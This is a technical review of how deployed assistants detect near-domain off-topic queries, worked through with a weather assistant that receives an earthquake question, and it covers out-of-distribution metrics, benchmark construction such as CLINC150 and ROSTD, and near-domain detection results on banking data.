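# Detecting off-topic queries close to a system's domain: out-of-distribution benchmarks and uncertainty methods

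## An earthquake question put to a weather assistant

Out-of-scope detection is the task of recognising requests that a deployed AI system should not try to answer. For example, the operator of an airline's booking chatbot or a scientific database's help desk wants it to answer one kind of question and decline or redirect everything else. Most methods for this come from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a wider research field that tries to flag inputs that come from a different distribution than a stated reference dataset. Many of these methods measure how uncertain a model is about an input and treat high uncertainty as a sign that the input is out of distribution.

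A hypothetical weather assistant answers questions about forecasts and weather warnings. One user asks whether the storm will reach the coast tonight. Another asks, "Was that an earthquake just now, and will there be more?" A third wants a recipe for carbonara. The storm question is an in-scope query, meaning one the operator wants the assistant to handle. The other two are out of scope. The recipe request is a far-domain query because it has little in common with in-scope queries. The earthquake question is a near-domain query because it shares subject matter, vocabulary and purpose with the storm question. Both concern a natural hazard at a particular place and time, and both come from someone who wants to know whether they are safe.

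Operators can expect more off-topic questions like the earthquake one than requests for recipes, because people usually have some idea of what a system is for. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, left inputs meant for an entirely different task out of their study for this reason. Chen and Yu (2022), in *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them*, give the typical case of a customer who asks about frequent-flyer miles when the agent can only make or change reservations. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a real assistant for scientists who deposit protein structures in a public database. Its list of questions that the help desk's documents may not cover includes those about general scientific concepts and about experimental techniques unrelated to depositing a structure, which a structural biologist would naturally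 ask.

Near-domain queries are also harder to detect. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) tests ways of confining a language model to a set subject, using out-of-scope texts from other datasets and from different topic classes within the same dataset as the in-scope texts. Detection was substantially harder for the same-dataset texts, which share the in-scope texts' surface form and differ only in fine-grained meaning.

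### Four boundaries under one name

Calling the earthquake question "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means little unless the reference set is named. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal argue that researchers use the term ambiguously, and that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when it applies only in limited cases. For a deployed assistant, the term can refer to at least four different boundaries.

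One is the edge of the language model's pretraining data, the very large body of text from which the model first learned. Earthquakes and carbonara are both well inside it, and it is hard to find anything clearly outside. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training their own small model, with 25 million parameters, on machine-written stories that they expected to contain no typos. They could then add typos and be fairly confident that the model had never been trained on any. Nobody can keep track of training data this closely for a commercial model trained on much of the web.

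The data a classifier was trained on sets a much narrower boundary. Many assistants pass each query through an intent classifier, a model that sorts queries by the action or type of answer the user wants. The weather assistant's classifier might have three labels, "forecast", "warning" and "past weather", and a few thousand example queries for each. No label fits the earthquake question. Researchers call this a semantic shift, meaning that the features that determine the label have changed, here because a new class has appeared. In a background shift, the features that change don't affect the label. Arora and colleagues' example of a semantic shift is a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. Their example of a background shift is a film-review classifier that receives book reviews, where "book" replaces "movie" but "beautifully" still indicates praise. Computer-vision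 papers usually call such label-preserving changes covariate shift.

An operator wants the assistant to handle the two kinds of shift in opposite ways. A storm question that uses fishing slang or an unfamiliar place name is a background shift relative to the classifier's examples, and the assistant should answer it. Chen and Yu point out that a system can infer from context that "Puffville" is a destination even if the name never occurred in training. A detector that flags everything unfamiliar would reject these questions along with the one about the earthquake.

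The operator's scope can differ from what the classifier learns, because the training examples reflect that scope only as well as the people collecting them managed to capture it. Both can differ from the set of queries that the system answers correctly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define this set in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* as every input x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true answer. They argue that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it rejects wrong answers, because a model can answer unfamiliar inputs correctly and familiar ones incorrectly.

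Their main illustration is an image classifier whose test pictures they made progressively brighter. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and no step marks the point where the pictures become out-of-distribution. Text behaves similarly. A classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on one set of film reviews judged 94.4% of local business reviews correctly, slightly more than its 93.8% on film reviews. By contrast, when Suresh and colleagues put typos into 5% of the words in a standard set of exam questions, the accuracy of the language model Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 66.7% to 51.0%, although the subject matter had not changed.

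For the weather assistant, the four boundaries cut like this (the entries are illustrative):

| Query | Pretraining data | Classifier's training data | Operator's scope | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the storm reach the coast tonight? | inside | inside | inside | likely, given a live forecast |
| The same question in fishing slang | inside | outside | inside | fairly likely |
| Was that an earthquake just now? | inside | outside (semantic shift) | outside | no, without seismic data |
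| Why do earthquakes cause tsunamis? | inside | outside (semantic shift) | outside | likely |
| How do I make carbonara? | inside | outside (semantic shift) | outside | likely |

The two earthquake questions cause trouble because they are inside the pretraining data but outside the operator's scope. A large language model is trained on a lot of text about earthquakes, so its uncertainty may be low when it explains why they cause tsunamis. Guérin and colleagues note that a classifier with fixed labels can never be correct on a new class, so any input from a new class gets a wrong answer. This doesn't hold for an assistant that writes free text, because it can answer a question outside its scope correctly.

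*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a diagnosis or a choice of treatment from an assistant meant only to explain a clinical research platform's configuration and documentation. Answering could breach regulation or professional norms even if the medical content is right. Weather is less regulated than medicine, but the operator of a weather assistant may have similar reasons to keep it from giving earthquake safety advice.

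Aviation engineers have started to build these distinctions into their monitors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) separates three checks: whether an input plausibly belongs to the aircraft's operating environment, whether the model's outputs are statistically unusual, and whether the model's internal representation contains the features that a sound prediction needs. An image can pass the first two checks and fail the third. The paper calls that failure "out-of-model-scope", a term that Guérin and colleagues use simply for wrong answers. Neither use of "scope" refers to what the operator has decided to support.

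### Scope is the operator's choice

Weather agencies differ in whether they also handle earthquakes, so an earthquake question may be on-topic for a weather assistant. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) lists both forecasting services and the monitoring of earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanic activity among its activities. JMA's *Earthquakes and Tsunamis* (2025) describes a network of about 300 of the agency's own seismometers, round-the-clock monitoring, and early warnings sent by television, radio and mobile phone. The agency's one-sheet guide to disaster information covers heavy rain, typhoons, earthquakes and volcanoes together. An assistant built for the public JMA serves could reasonably treat "Was that an earthquake just now?" as a core question.

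In the United States, different agencies handle weather and earthquakes. The National Weather Service gives its mission as weather, water and climate data, forecasts and warnings. According to USGS's *What We Do*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) is the federal agency responsible for monitoring earthquakes and notifying people of them. The two agencies' work overlaps on tsunamis. According to the National Weather Service's *Federal Agency Partners*, its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), operates the country's tsunami warning system, the Weather Service leads NOAA's part in the national tsunami programme, and USGS and its partners supply seismic data to the warning centres. An assistant with the Weather Service's remit might therefore have to answer "Is a tsunami coming?" but refer "Was that an earthquake?" to USGS, even though a frightened person on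 the coast would probably send both questions in one message.

A detection method that uses only the words of the query and a general-purpose language model gives the earthquake question the same score in Tokyo and in Washington, although the correct decision differs. The American operator could set a stricter cut-off, but that would also reject every in-scope question with a similar score. The method therefore needs information about the system's scope, whether from training examples, a list of supported intents or a written description.

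### Scores, thresholds and two error measures

Nearly all the methods compute a detection score for each query, which the system compares with a threshold to decide whether to accept the query or flag it. A common score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that a classifier gives its top class. A high MSP means the query looks normal, so 1 minus MSP can measure how suspect it is. In the invented scores below, higher means more suspect.

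| In-scope query | Score | Out-of-scope query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the storm reach the coast tonight? | 0.05 | Was that an earthquake just now? | 0.25 |
| Do I need an umbrella tomorrow? | 0.10 | Is the volcano about to erupt? | 0.40 |
| How windy will Sunday be? | 0.20 | Does my insurance cover flood damage? | 0.55 |
| Is there snow on the pass? | 0.30 | How do I make carbonara? | 0.80 |
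| What does the purple patch on the radar mean? | 0.60 | Translate this contract into French. | 0.90 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-scope query gets a more suspect score than a randomly chosen in-scope one. Five out-of-scope and five in-scope queries make 25 pairs. The earthquake question scores above three of the in-scope queries, the volcano and insurance questions above four each, and the last two above all five. The out-of-scope query therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods, but it doesn't measure how a method performs at the threshold an operator picks.

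FPR95 (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of out-of-scope queries that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the in-scope ones. With only five in-scope queries, the threshold has to accept all five, since four would be 80%. It must therefore accept a score of 0.60, which also lets in the earthquake, volcano and insurance questions. Those are three of the five out-of-scope queries, so FPR95 is 60%.

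All three are near-domain queries. On these alone, the AUROC is 11/15, or about 0.73, and FPR95 is 100%. On the two far queries, the recipe and the contract, the AUROC is 1 and FPR95 is zero. The pooled AUROC of 0.84 therefore depends on the test's mix of near and far queries, which is one reason to examine how benchmarks choose their queries.

Papers also define the 95% measure in opposite directions. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the definition above, where the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution examples and the error is the share of OOD examples that it also accepts. Arora and colleagues set the threshold to flag 95% of OOD examples, and the error is the share of in-distribution examples that it also flags. On the toy scores, their version would flag everything scoring 0.25 or higher, wrongly including the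 snow and radar questions, so the error would be 40% instead of 60%. The AUROC is 0.84 either way. Anyone comparing these figures across papers has to check which group the 95% refers to and whether high or low scores indicate OOD examples, since many papers use low scores.

### Three questions inside "is it detectable?"

A detector could miss the earthquake question for any of three reasons, and its score alone is not enough to determine which. A fix for one cause may not help with the others.

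A detector that uses a neural network's representation can flag the earthquake question only if the representation contains information that separates it from in-scope queries. The representation is the list of numbers the network computes from an input, and it keeps the distinctions that helped in training. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that has only learned to tell trucks from cars. Training did not require it to learn what makes a dog different, and the features it did learn may place the dog among the trucks. Likewise, a classifier that separates forecasts from warnings might come to rely on signs of urgency and words for time, both of which are common in the earthquake question. Researchers test for the missing information by training an oracle classifier on in-scope and out-of-scope examples together. A deployed detector rarely gets such examples, so the oracle serves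 as an estimate of what information is there to find. Its success shows that the information is present, but its failure doesn't show that the information is absent, because a different kind of classifier might have succeeded.

The detection score may not use that information. Arora and colleagues took Wikipedia texts in 14 classes, treated four classes as in-distribution and the other ten as OOD, and trained an oracle on word counts alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.996. A score based on how probable a language model found each text reached only 0.754 on the same task, so it failed to use much of the information in the words, which was nearly all that the task required. According to Li and colleagues, classifier confidence has a different weakness, because it reflects uncertainty about which of the known labels is right, not about whether any of them applies. A classifier could label "Was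 that an earthquake just now?" as "warning" with high confidence, but have low confidence on an ordinary question that falls between "forecast" and "warning".

A detector needs a definition of which topics the system covers. Even if its representation separates earthquakes from storms perfectly and its score responds to the difference, flagging an earthquake question as off-topic would be a mistake at JMA, which covers both. In the protein help desk, a separate call to a language model labels each message on-topic or off-topic before the system searches its documents, and a further instruction tells the main model to admit when the retrieved passages are insufficient. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* describes the topic filter as a way to remove clearly off-topic messages. A general chemistry question from a structural biologist is harder to classify, and the result depends on how precisely someone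 has written down what counts as on-topic.

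## How benchmarks choose their out-of-distribution examples

A benchmark for out-of-scope detection needs in-distribution examples, which define what counts as normal, and out-of-distribution (OOD) examples for the detector to flag. To get the OOD examples, researchers usually take texts from an unrelated dataset, remove some classes from a dataset and test on those, or pay people to write requests that the system doesn't support. The choice matters a lot because a detector can flag nearly every film review sent to a classifier of newsgroup posts and still accept most earthquake questions sent to a weather assistant.

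### Pairing two unrelated datasets

The easiest option is to treat one existing dataset as in-distribution and another as OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, describes this as the common practice, with OOD datasets chosen to share no categories with the in-distribution one. For text, *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* uses 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups, as the in-distribution set. The paper's OOD texts include film reviews from the IMDB and SST-2 datasets.

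Newsgroup posts and film reviews differ in subject, but also in length, layout and tone. A benchmark that pairs them therefore combines a semantic shift with a background shift, and a detector can do well by responding to either.

An experiment in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* suggests how much the background alone can contribute. Arora and colleagues paired SST-2 with IMDB, two sets of film reviews that share the labels positive and negative but differ in length. An oracle classifier that used only word counts separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 1.00. A score based on the probability a language model assigned to each text reached 0.979, while MSP reached 0.662. A detector can therefore separate two datasets almost perfectly even when they have the same subject, so a high score on an unrelated pair is weak evidence that the detector responds to subject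 matter at all.

The earthquake question has none of these easy cues. It is about as short and conversational as the storm question, and was probably typed on the same phone.

### Holding out classes

One way to choose OOD examples is to remove one or more classes from the training data and use them as the OOD set at test time. All the texts come from the same source, so their style stays roughly constant and the shift is mostly semantic.

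SNIPS, a popular dataset for this, contains about 15,000 requests to a voice assistant across seven intents, such as "GetWeather", "BookRestaurant" and "PlayMusic", but no out-of-scope requests. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) followed an earlier procedure in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*. They kept a random selection of intents that together covered at least 75% of the training examples, dropped the others from training, and relabelled them as a single OOD class in the validation and test data.

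The results depended heavily on which intents were dropped. Over five random selections, maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an average AUROC of 0.935. With the threshold set to catch 95% of out-of-distribution requests, its false-alarm rate averaged 17%, with a spread of plus or minus 18 points. The validation and test sets are also small, at 700 requests each.

Requests from the same dataset can still be far apart in subject. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* holds out the intents "GetWeather" and "BookRestaurant" and calls them near-OOD. The five intents it keeps are about adding songs to playlists, playing music, rating books, finding creative works and finding film screenings. A request for tomorrow's forecast is far from all of these subjects and counts as near-OOD only because it comes from the same dataset.

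The paper's other hold-out test uses AG News, a set of news articles in four classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Each class takes a turn as the in-distribution set, with the other three as OOD. The classes sometimes overlap. When Business was the in-distribution class, the Sci/Tech articles that the paper's detector scored as most normal were mainly financial stories, such as Gateway's quarterly loss and Intel's higher profits. When Sci/Tech was the in-distribution class, the Business articles scored as most normal included one on Microsoft's messaging software and another on a mobile network upgrade. The benchmark counts all of these as detector errors, although a human editor might well have put them in the same classes as the detector did.

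Shared vocabulary can also make a hold-out test hard. Arora and colleagues split a collection of HuffPost articles, using the five most frequent classes as in-distribution and the other 36 as OOD, and trained the same word-count oracle. Its AUROC was 0.72, lower than the 0.789 that MSP achieved without seeing any OOD examples. Word counts had identified the source of film reviews perfectly, but they were much less useful for telling new topics from old ones within a single publication.

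### CLINC150: queries from mistakes and outside topics

Neither method produces requests that people wrote to an assistant that couldn't handle them. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) at Clinc, a company that builds conversational assistants, set out to collect such requests in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. The paper didn't name the dataset, and other researchers started calling it CLINC150, according to Clinc's public repository for the data, *oos-eval*.

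The dataset has 23,700 short English queries. Of these, 22,500 are in scope and cover 150 intents, 15 in each of ten domains: banking, credit cards, work, travel, cars and commuting, home, kitchen and dining, utilities, small talk, and "meta" requests such as changing the assistant's language. Each intent has 100 queries for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Larson and colleagues chose 100 training queries because a team with a limited budget could collect about that many.

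The other 1,200 queries are out of scope. Some are mistakes by crowd workers who tried to write a query for one of the 150 intents but produced one that matched none of them. Workers wrote the rest in response to prompts on topics that the researchers had found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. No prompt contributed more than four queries, which kept the set varied. The paper's examples include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom".

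Collecting out-of-scope queries was laborious because someone had to check each candidate against all 150 intents. Only about 69% of the queries written for outside topics were out of scope. The researchers used 100 of the 1,200 out-of-scope queries for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and split them by prompt so that near-duplicates wouldn't appear in both training and test data. They also converted everything to lower case and removed punctuation at the ends of sentences.

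This gives a semantic shift with little change in style, since the same kind of worker wrote both groups of queries in the same kind of task. The released out-of-scope queries vary widely in how close they are to the supported subjects. They include "does our bank have free notary", which is close to the banking intents, and "where do black holes come from", which has little in common with any intent. Among about a hundred of these queries, none is about a natural hazard, and the closest to weather asks how to keep a windshield from fogging up in winter.

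The 2019 baselines help explain why the dataset became a standard test, though they are now mainly of historical interest. Larson and colleagues measured accuracy on in-scope queries and recall on out-of-scope queries, which is the share of those queries that the system flagged. They cared most about recall because a missed out-of-scope query gets a completely wrong response, whereas a false alarm only leads to a request to rephrase.

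BERT, then among the strongest pretrained language models available, classified 96.9% of in-scope queries correctly. When trained with "out of scope" as a 151st class, it flagged only 40.3% of the out-of-scope queries. Flagging queries when its top probability fell below a threshold instead caught 52.3%. Training the 151-class version with 250 out-of-scope examples instead of 100 raised its share to 59.2%. Rasa, a commercial-style toolkit also trained with the 250 examples, flagged the largest share in the study, 66.0%, but classified only 90.9% of in-scope queries correctly.

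They also tried a separate yes-or-no classifier that ran before the intent classifier. One version added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the 250 out-of-scope training queries. BERT's out-of-scope recall was 40.4% with this version, against 46.5% with a version that had fewer in-scope examples and no Wikipedia text. The Wikipedia sentences may not explain the gap, since the number of in-scope examples also differed and some simpler models did better with the Wikipedia version. Still, it's plausible that encyclopedia sentences teach a classifier little about unsupported requests, because they don't look like requests.

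### ROSTD: a weather assistant's benchmark

ROSTD (Real Out-of-Domain Sentences From Task-oriented Dialog) matches the running example most closely because its in-scope data are requests about weather, alarms and reminders. Gangal and colleagues took about 43,000 of these requests from an existing dataset and added roughly 4,590 new out-of-scope sentences.

Their annotation rules were stricter than CLINC150's. English-speaking annotators had to write sentences that were grammatical and made sense, so that a detector couldn't succeed by spotting gibberish. They saw five examples of every in-scope intent and could scroll through more. Two other people then judged each sentence. The researchers kept it if both found it out of scope and removed it if both found it in scope. A third person decided when the two disagreed. The researchers also removed anything shorter than three words.

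They then sorted the sentences by hand into six categories, which can overlap:

| Category | Share, where given here | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action the assistant can't perform ("overtly powerful") | 20.55% | fix a pot of coffee |
| Question about the user's past actions | | how much did I spend yesterday |
| Statement | | all Star Wars movie are great |
| Underspecified query | 33.94% | On what website can I order medication? |
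| Speculative question | | when is the next episode of General Hospital |
| Subjective question | 27.99% | What color goes well with navy blue? |

These categories describe why the assistant can't answer, not how close a sentence is to weather, and most of the examples have little to do with weather. None of the 13 sentences the paper uses to illustrate the categories is about a natural hazard. A good overall ROSTD result is therefore no evidence that a weather assistant would catch the earthquake question. A separate score on relevant sentences could provide some, if a search of the public data file for words such as "earthquake", "tsunami" and "volcano" finds enough of them.

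Gangal and colleagues describe ROSTD as more challenging than a hold-out test, but that depends on the detection method. MSP had an AUROC of 0.708 on ROSTD and 0.935 on SNIPS, while scoring each sentence by its probability under a simple language model worked much better on ROSTD (0.954) than on SNIPS (0.817). One likely reason is that different people, following different instructions, wrote ROSTD's in-scope and out-of-scope sentences. That could leave differences in wording for a language model to detect, even though the shift is meant to be semantic. SNIPS has less of this problem because its in-scope and out-of-scope sentences come from one collection.

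*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* runs one detector on all of these datasets, which allows a wider comparison. The detector compares the probability that Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google, assigns to a text before and after extra training on in-scope text.

| In-distribution set | OOD set | How the OOD set was chosen | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB film reviews | unrelated dataset | 0.998 |
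| SNIPS, five intents | weather and restaurant intents | held-out classes | 0.975 |
| ROSTD's in-scope requests | ROSTD's new sentences | written to be out of scope | 0.973 |
| CLINC150's 150 intents | CLINC150's out-of-scope queries | mistakes and outside topics | 0.866 |
| AG News, one class | the other three classes | held-out classes | 0.73 to 0.82 |

In the paper, only the film reviews count as far-OOD, and all the others count as near-OOD. The near-OOD results range from 0.73 to 0.975, so tests with that label vary widely in difficulty. The datasets also differ in size and in how broad their in-scope data is, so the method of choosing OOD examples can't explain the whole range.

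### What the image benchmarks corrected

Computer vision researchers have spent more time defining "near" and "far". Li and colleagues describe near-OOD points only as similar to the in-distribution data "in some way", and each benchmark uses a different kind of similarity.

In *OpenOOD*, the near-OOD sets have only a semantic shift, while the far-OOD sets also have an obvious background shift. The later version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), applies a similar idea to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as "bird" and "truck". The near-OOD sets are photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, and the far-OOD sets are digits, textures and scenes.

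Grouping out-of-distribution images by how close they are in meaning to the training classes works less well for ImageNet-1K, because its 1,000 classes are so varied that it's unclear which images are far from all of them. Zhang and colleagues instead tested existing detectors on each candidate set and put the harder sets in the near group, so "near" in this benchmark means "hard for current detectors". Detectors do worse on the near group largely because the researchers sorted the sets by difficulty, so this result can't show that closeness in meaning causes the difficulty.

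An OOD set can also be hard because many of its images are actually in-distribution. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K. They found objects from ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes in 59.5% of the images from a set of places and 57.0% of those from a set of species. Some of these images had labels that overlapped with ImageNet's, such as "hayfield" when ImageNet has a class for hay. In others, the object was in the background.

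Errors like these penalise better models. In one example, a strong classifier confidently recognised the oranges behind a flying fox, so the benchmark counted the picture as a missed OOD image. A weaker classifier mistook the same picture for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so it got credit for flagging the image as OOD. For one good detector, more than 85% of the images it apparently missed in the species set contained an in-distribution object.

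Bitterwolf and colleagues responded with NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes that they checked one by one. *OpenOOD v1.5* includes NINCO in its near group, whose only other set is SSB-hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues found in-distribution objects in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they inspected, so some of that set's difficulty may come from wrong labels.

Another problem is that images from a new source may differ in background as well as in class. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) addressed this by taking both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images from the larger ImageNet collection. They removed candidate classes above or below an ImageNet-1K class in the semantic hierarchy, then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and six more checking the images. The resulting benchmark has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

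They used it to test nine detectors on 13 network designs. Newer detectors were even more sensitive than MSP to background shift, and barely better at detecting new classes. In one demonstration, zooming in on a photo of an ostrich didn't change the classifier's answer but moved the photo almost 40% down two detectors' rankings, towards the OOD end. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the same approach by dividing closely related ImageNet labels between the in-distribution and OOD sets.

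*ImageNet-OOD* leaves out classes whose OOD status is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues point out that a classifier trained only to tell dogs from vehicles could equally be an animal-versus-vehicle classifier, so it's unclear whether a cat is OOD or just an unusual animal. An earthquake question raises the same problem for a classifier with a "warning" label, because the classifier may have learned something closer to "natural hazard". Removing such cases makes a benchmark's labels more reliable, but it also removes some of the near-domain examples that an operator would most want to test.

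### Why the same queries can be near or far

Whether a query is near the domain depends on what the assistant supports. For example, researchers have given CLINC150's out-of-scope queries opposite labels. *All Generalization OOD CLINC150*, a repackaged version of the data, labels them near-OOD and uses business reviews, film reviews and news as far-OOD. But Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, treat them as out-of-domain for an assistant that handles only banking or only credit cards. In a sample of 100, they found just four banking queries and no credit-card queries.

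Both labels can be right. Let d(q, s) be some measure of how different a query q is from a supported request s. The distance from q to the whole scope S is then the distance to the closest supported request:

D(q, S) = min d(q, s), taken over all s in S.

If the operator adds more supported requests, this minimum can only fall or stay the same. A 150-intent assistant has many more supported requests that an out-of-scope query could resemble than a 15-intent assistant does. The table applies this to four of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. The labels are rough judgements of subject and purpose.

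| Out-of-scope query | Banking-only assistant | 150-intent assistant |
|---|---|---|
| does our bank have free notary | near | near |
| create a contact labeled mom | far | near, because it can send texts to contacts |
| how are my sports teams doing | far | fairly far |
| where do black holes come from | far | far |

All four would be far from the weather assistant's domain. An operator who tested it on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries would mostly learn whether it rejects requests about banks, phones and sports. Even after a perfect result, the operator wouldn't know how it handles questions about earthquakes.

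Breadth creates a second difficulty that the formula leaves out, because a threshold has to accept nearly all in-scope queries, and these vary more when an assistant covers ten domains. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* attributes its method's poor results on CLINC150 to the 150 narrow intents sharing too many of the internal features the method relied on. With the smaller of two Gemma models, the method's AUROC was 0.739 on CLINC150 and 0.953 on ROSTD.

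### What the benchmarks leave out

All of these benchmarks measure closeness to a dataset, and their labels are fixed. If ROSTD does contain a question about earthquakes, it is labeled out of scope. That label would be right for an assistant that covers the US Weather Service's responsibilities but wrong for one at JMA, so an operator can reuse the queries but has to relabel them. OffTopicEval, a newer benchmark for language-model assistants, instead starts from a description of each assistant's purpose.

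Held-out classes also represent users' mistakes poorly. Larson and colleagues object that these classes are few, coherent and substantially different from the in-distribution ones. A class such as "GetWeather" is a designed feature with a clear definition and many examples. Real unsupported requests are more varied, because users misjudge an assistant's abilities in many ways.

Paying people to write out-of-scope queries doesn't fully solve this problem. ROSTD's annotators had seen examples of every supported intent, which most users never do, and their task was to avoid those intents. That probably encouraged them to pick clearly unrelated topics, such as coffee and Star Wars. The worker mistakes in CLINC150 are more promising because workers wrote them while trying to express a supported intent. However, they have the same "oos" label in the released data as queries on outside topics, so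 researchers would have to sort the queries again to score the mistakes separately.

That single label also covers near cases, such as the notary question, and far ones, such as the black-hole question. ROSTD's six categories don't separate the two, because none of them corresponds to closeness to the system's domain.

Some messages don't fit either label because only part of the message is in scope. Every query in CLINC150 has a single intent, and Clinc's repository leaves multi-intent queries to future work. If a user asks about a tsunami and an earthquake in one message to an assistant that covers only what the Weather Service does, flagging the whole message would withhold a tsunami warning, while accepting it could produce an answer about earthquakes that the operator never approved.

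Finally, a pretrained model may already have been exposed to the topic of a held-out class. When researchers remove "GetWeather" from the SNIPS training data, a classifier trained from scratch never sees a weather request, but one built on BERT or Gemma has already been trained on text about weather. Removing the class only means that no label corresponds to it. This test can still measure whether a detector separates supported topics from unsupported ones, but it no longer measures how a model responds to something new. *OpenOOD v1.5* normally allows training only on in-distribution images, but makes an exception to include large pretrained vision models. CLINC150 and ROSTD have also been public since 2019, so more recent language models may have been trained on the test queries themselves.

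## Detection results for unsupported requests within one domain

Hardly any of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries are about banking or credit cards, so the operator of a banking assistant can't learn much from them about unsupported banking requests. Zhang and colleagues therefore built two datasets that separately test a classifier on unsupported requests from inside its domain and on requests from outside it.

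### Holding out some of a bank's intents

CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS treats CLINC150's banking and credit-card domains as two separate assistants. Zhang and colleagues kept ten of each domain's 15 intents in scope and held out five, chosen for their similarity in meaning to some of the ten. For example, the banking assistant handles questions about a bill's balance or a blocked account, but not questions about a bill's due date or requests to freeze an account.

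BANKING77-OOS comes from BANKING77, a set of about 13,000 customer-service queries covering 77 banking intents. The researchers held out 27 intents at random and kept 50. Because all the queries are about banking, many of the held-out intents closely resemble ones that were kept. For example, the assistant supports questions about a failed top-up but not about top-up limits. Both datasets use CLINC150's original out-of-scope queries for the far-domain test.

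Most of these held-out requests are closer to the assistant's scope than an earthquake question is to a storm question. They are more like a question about river levels sent to an assistant that gives only flood warnings. So the earthquake question is probably somewhat easier to detect than the results below suggest.

Zhang and colleagues tested five pretrained language models, including BERT and its successor RoBERTa. They trained each one as an intent classifier with only five or ten examples per intent. The classifier accepts a query if its MSP is above a threshold δ, and otherwise flags it. They chose the δ that maximised

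A_in + R_oos

on a development set, which is data kept apart for such choices. A_in is the share of in-scope queries that get the right intent, with a flagged query counted as wrong. R_oos is out-of-scope recall. No out-of-scope examples went into training, but the development set did contain some, near ones for the near test and far ones for the far test. An operator without such examples couldn't set the threshold this well.

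### Near-domain recall and its cost

RoBERTa did best overall. Its results, in percent, were:

| Assistant | Examples per intent | Near: in-scope accuracy | Near: recall | Far: in-scope accuracy | Far: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 5 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 97.0 |
| Banking | 10 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 89.2 | 95.6 |
| Credit cards | 5 | 64.5 | 86.8 | 81.2 | 96.7 |
| Credit cards | 10 | 81.0 | 83.9 | 87.5 | 94.6 |
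| BANKING77-OOS | 5 | 43.0 | 83.1 | 62.1 | 93.9 |
| BANKING77-OOS | 10 | 59.7 | 79.1 | 70.3 | 94.0 |

The top row gives the cleanest comparison because in-scope accuracy is the same in both tests, so the threshold probably was too. The classifier missed about 22% of the near-domain requests and 3% of the far-domain ones.

The threshold changed in the other rows, so recall alone is misleading. With five examples per intent, the credit-card assistant appears to have a smaller gap, of about 10 points, but its near-domain threshold was so strict that in-scope accuracy was also 17 points lower. Doubling the examples for the banking assistant raised near-domain recall by 8 points but lowered in-scope accuracy by 7, so their sum barely changed. With five examples per intent, two of the weaker models, ALBERT and ELECTRA, had slightly higher recall on near-domain banking requests than on far ones,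 but with in-scope accuracy 9 to 11 points lower.

Adding the two measures, as the threshold rule does, gives a fairer comparison. The sum was lower in the near-domain test for all 30 combinations of model, assistant and number of examples, by between 8 and 33 points. A system that flags everything would score 100 on this sum. ALBERT, with five examples per intent, scored only 110 on the near-domain half of BANKING77-OOS, because it flagged most supported requests along with the unsupported ones.

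### A precision gap that comes mostly from set size

Zhang and colleagues also report precision, the share of flagged queries that are out of scope. For the banking assistant with five examples per intent, RoBERTa's precision was 78.6% in the near-domain test and 92.9% in the far-domain test. This gap may be further evidence that near-domain requests are harder, but the different sizes of the test sets could also contribute to it. Both tests use the same 500 in-scope queries, while the near-domain test has 350 out-of-scope queries and the far-domain test has 1,000.

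The published figures are enough to work out the number of false alarms, at least approximately:

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope queries | 350 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged (recall × queries) | 274 | 970 |
| Flagged in total (correct ÷ precision) | 349 | 1,044 |
| False alarms | 75 | 74 |

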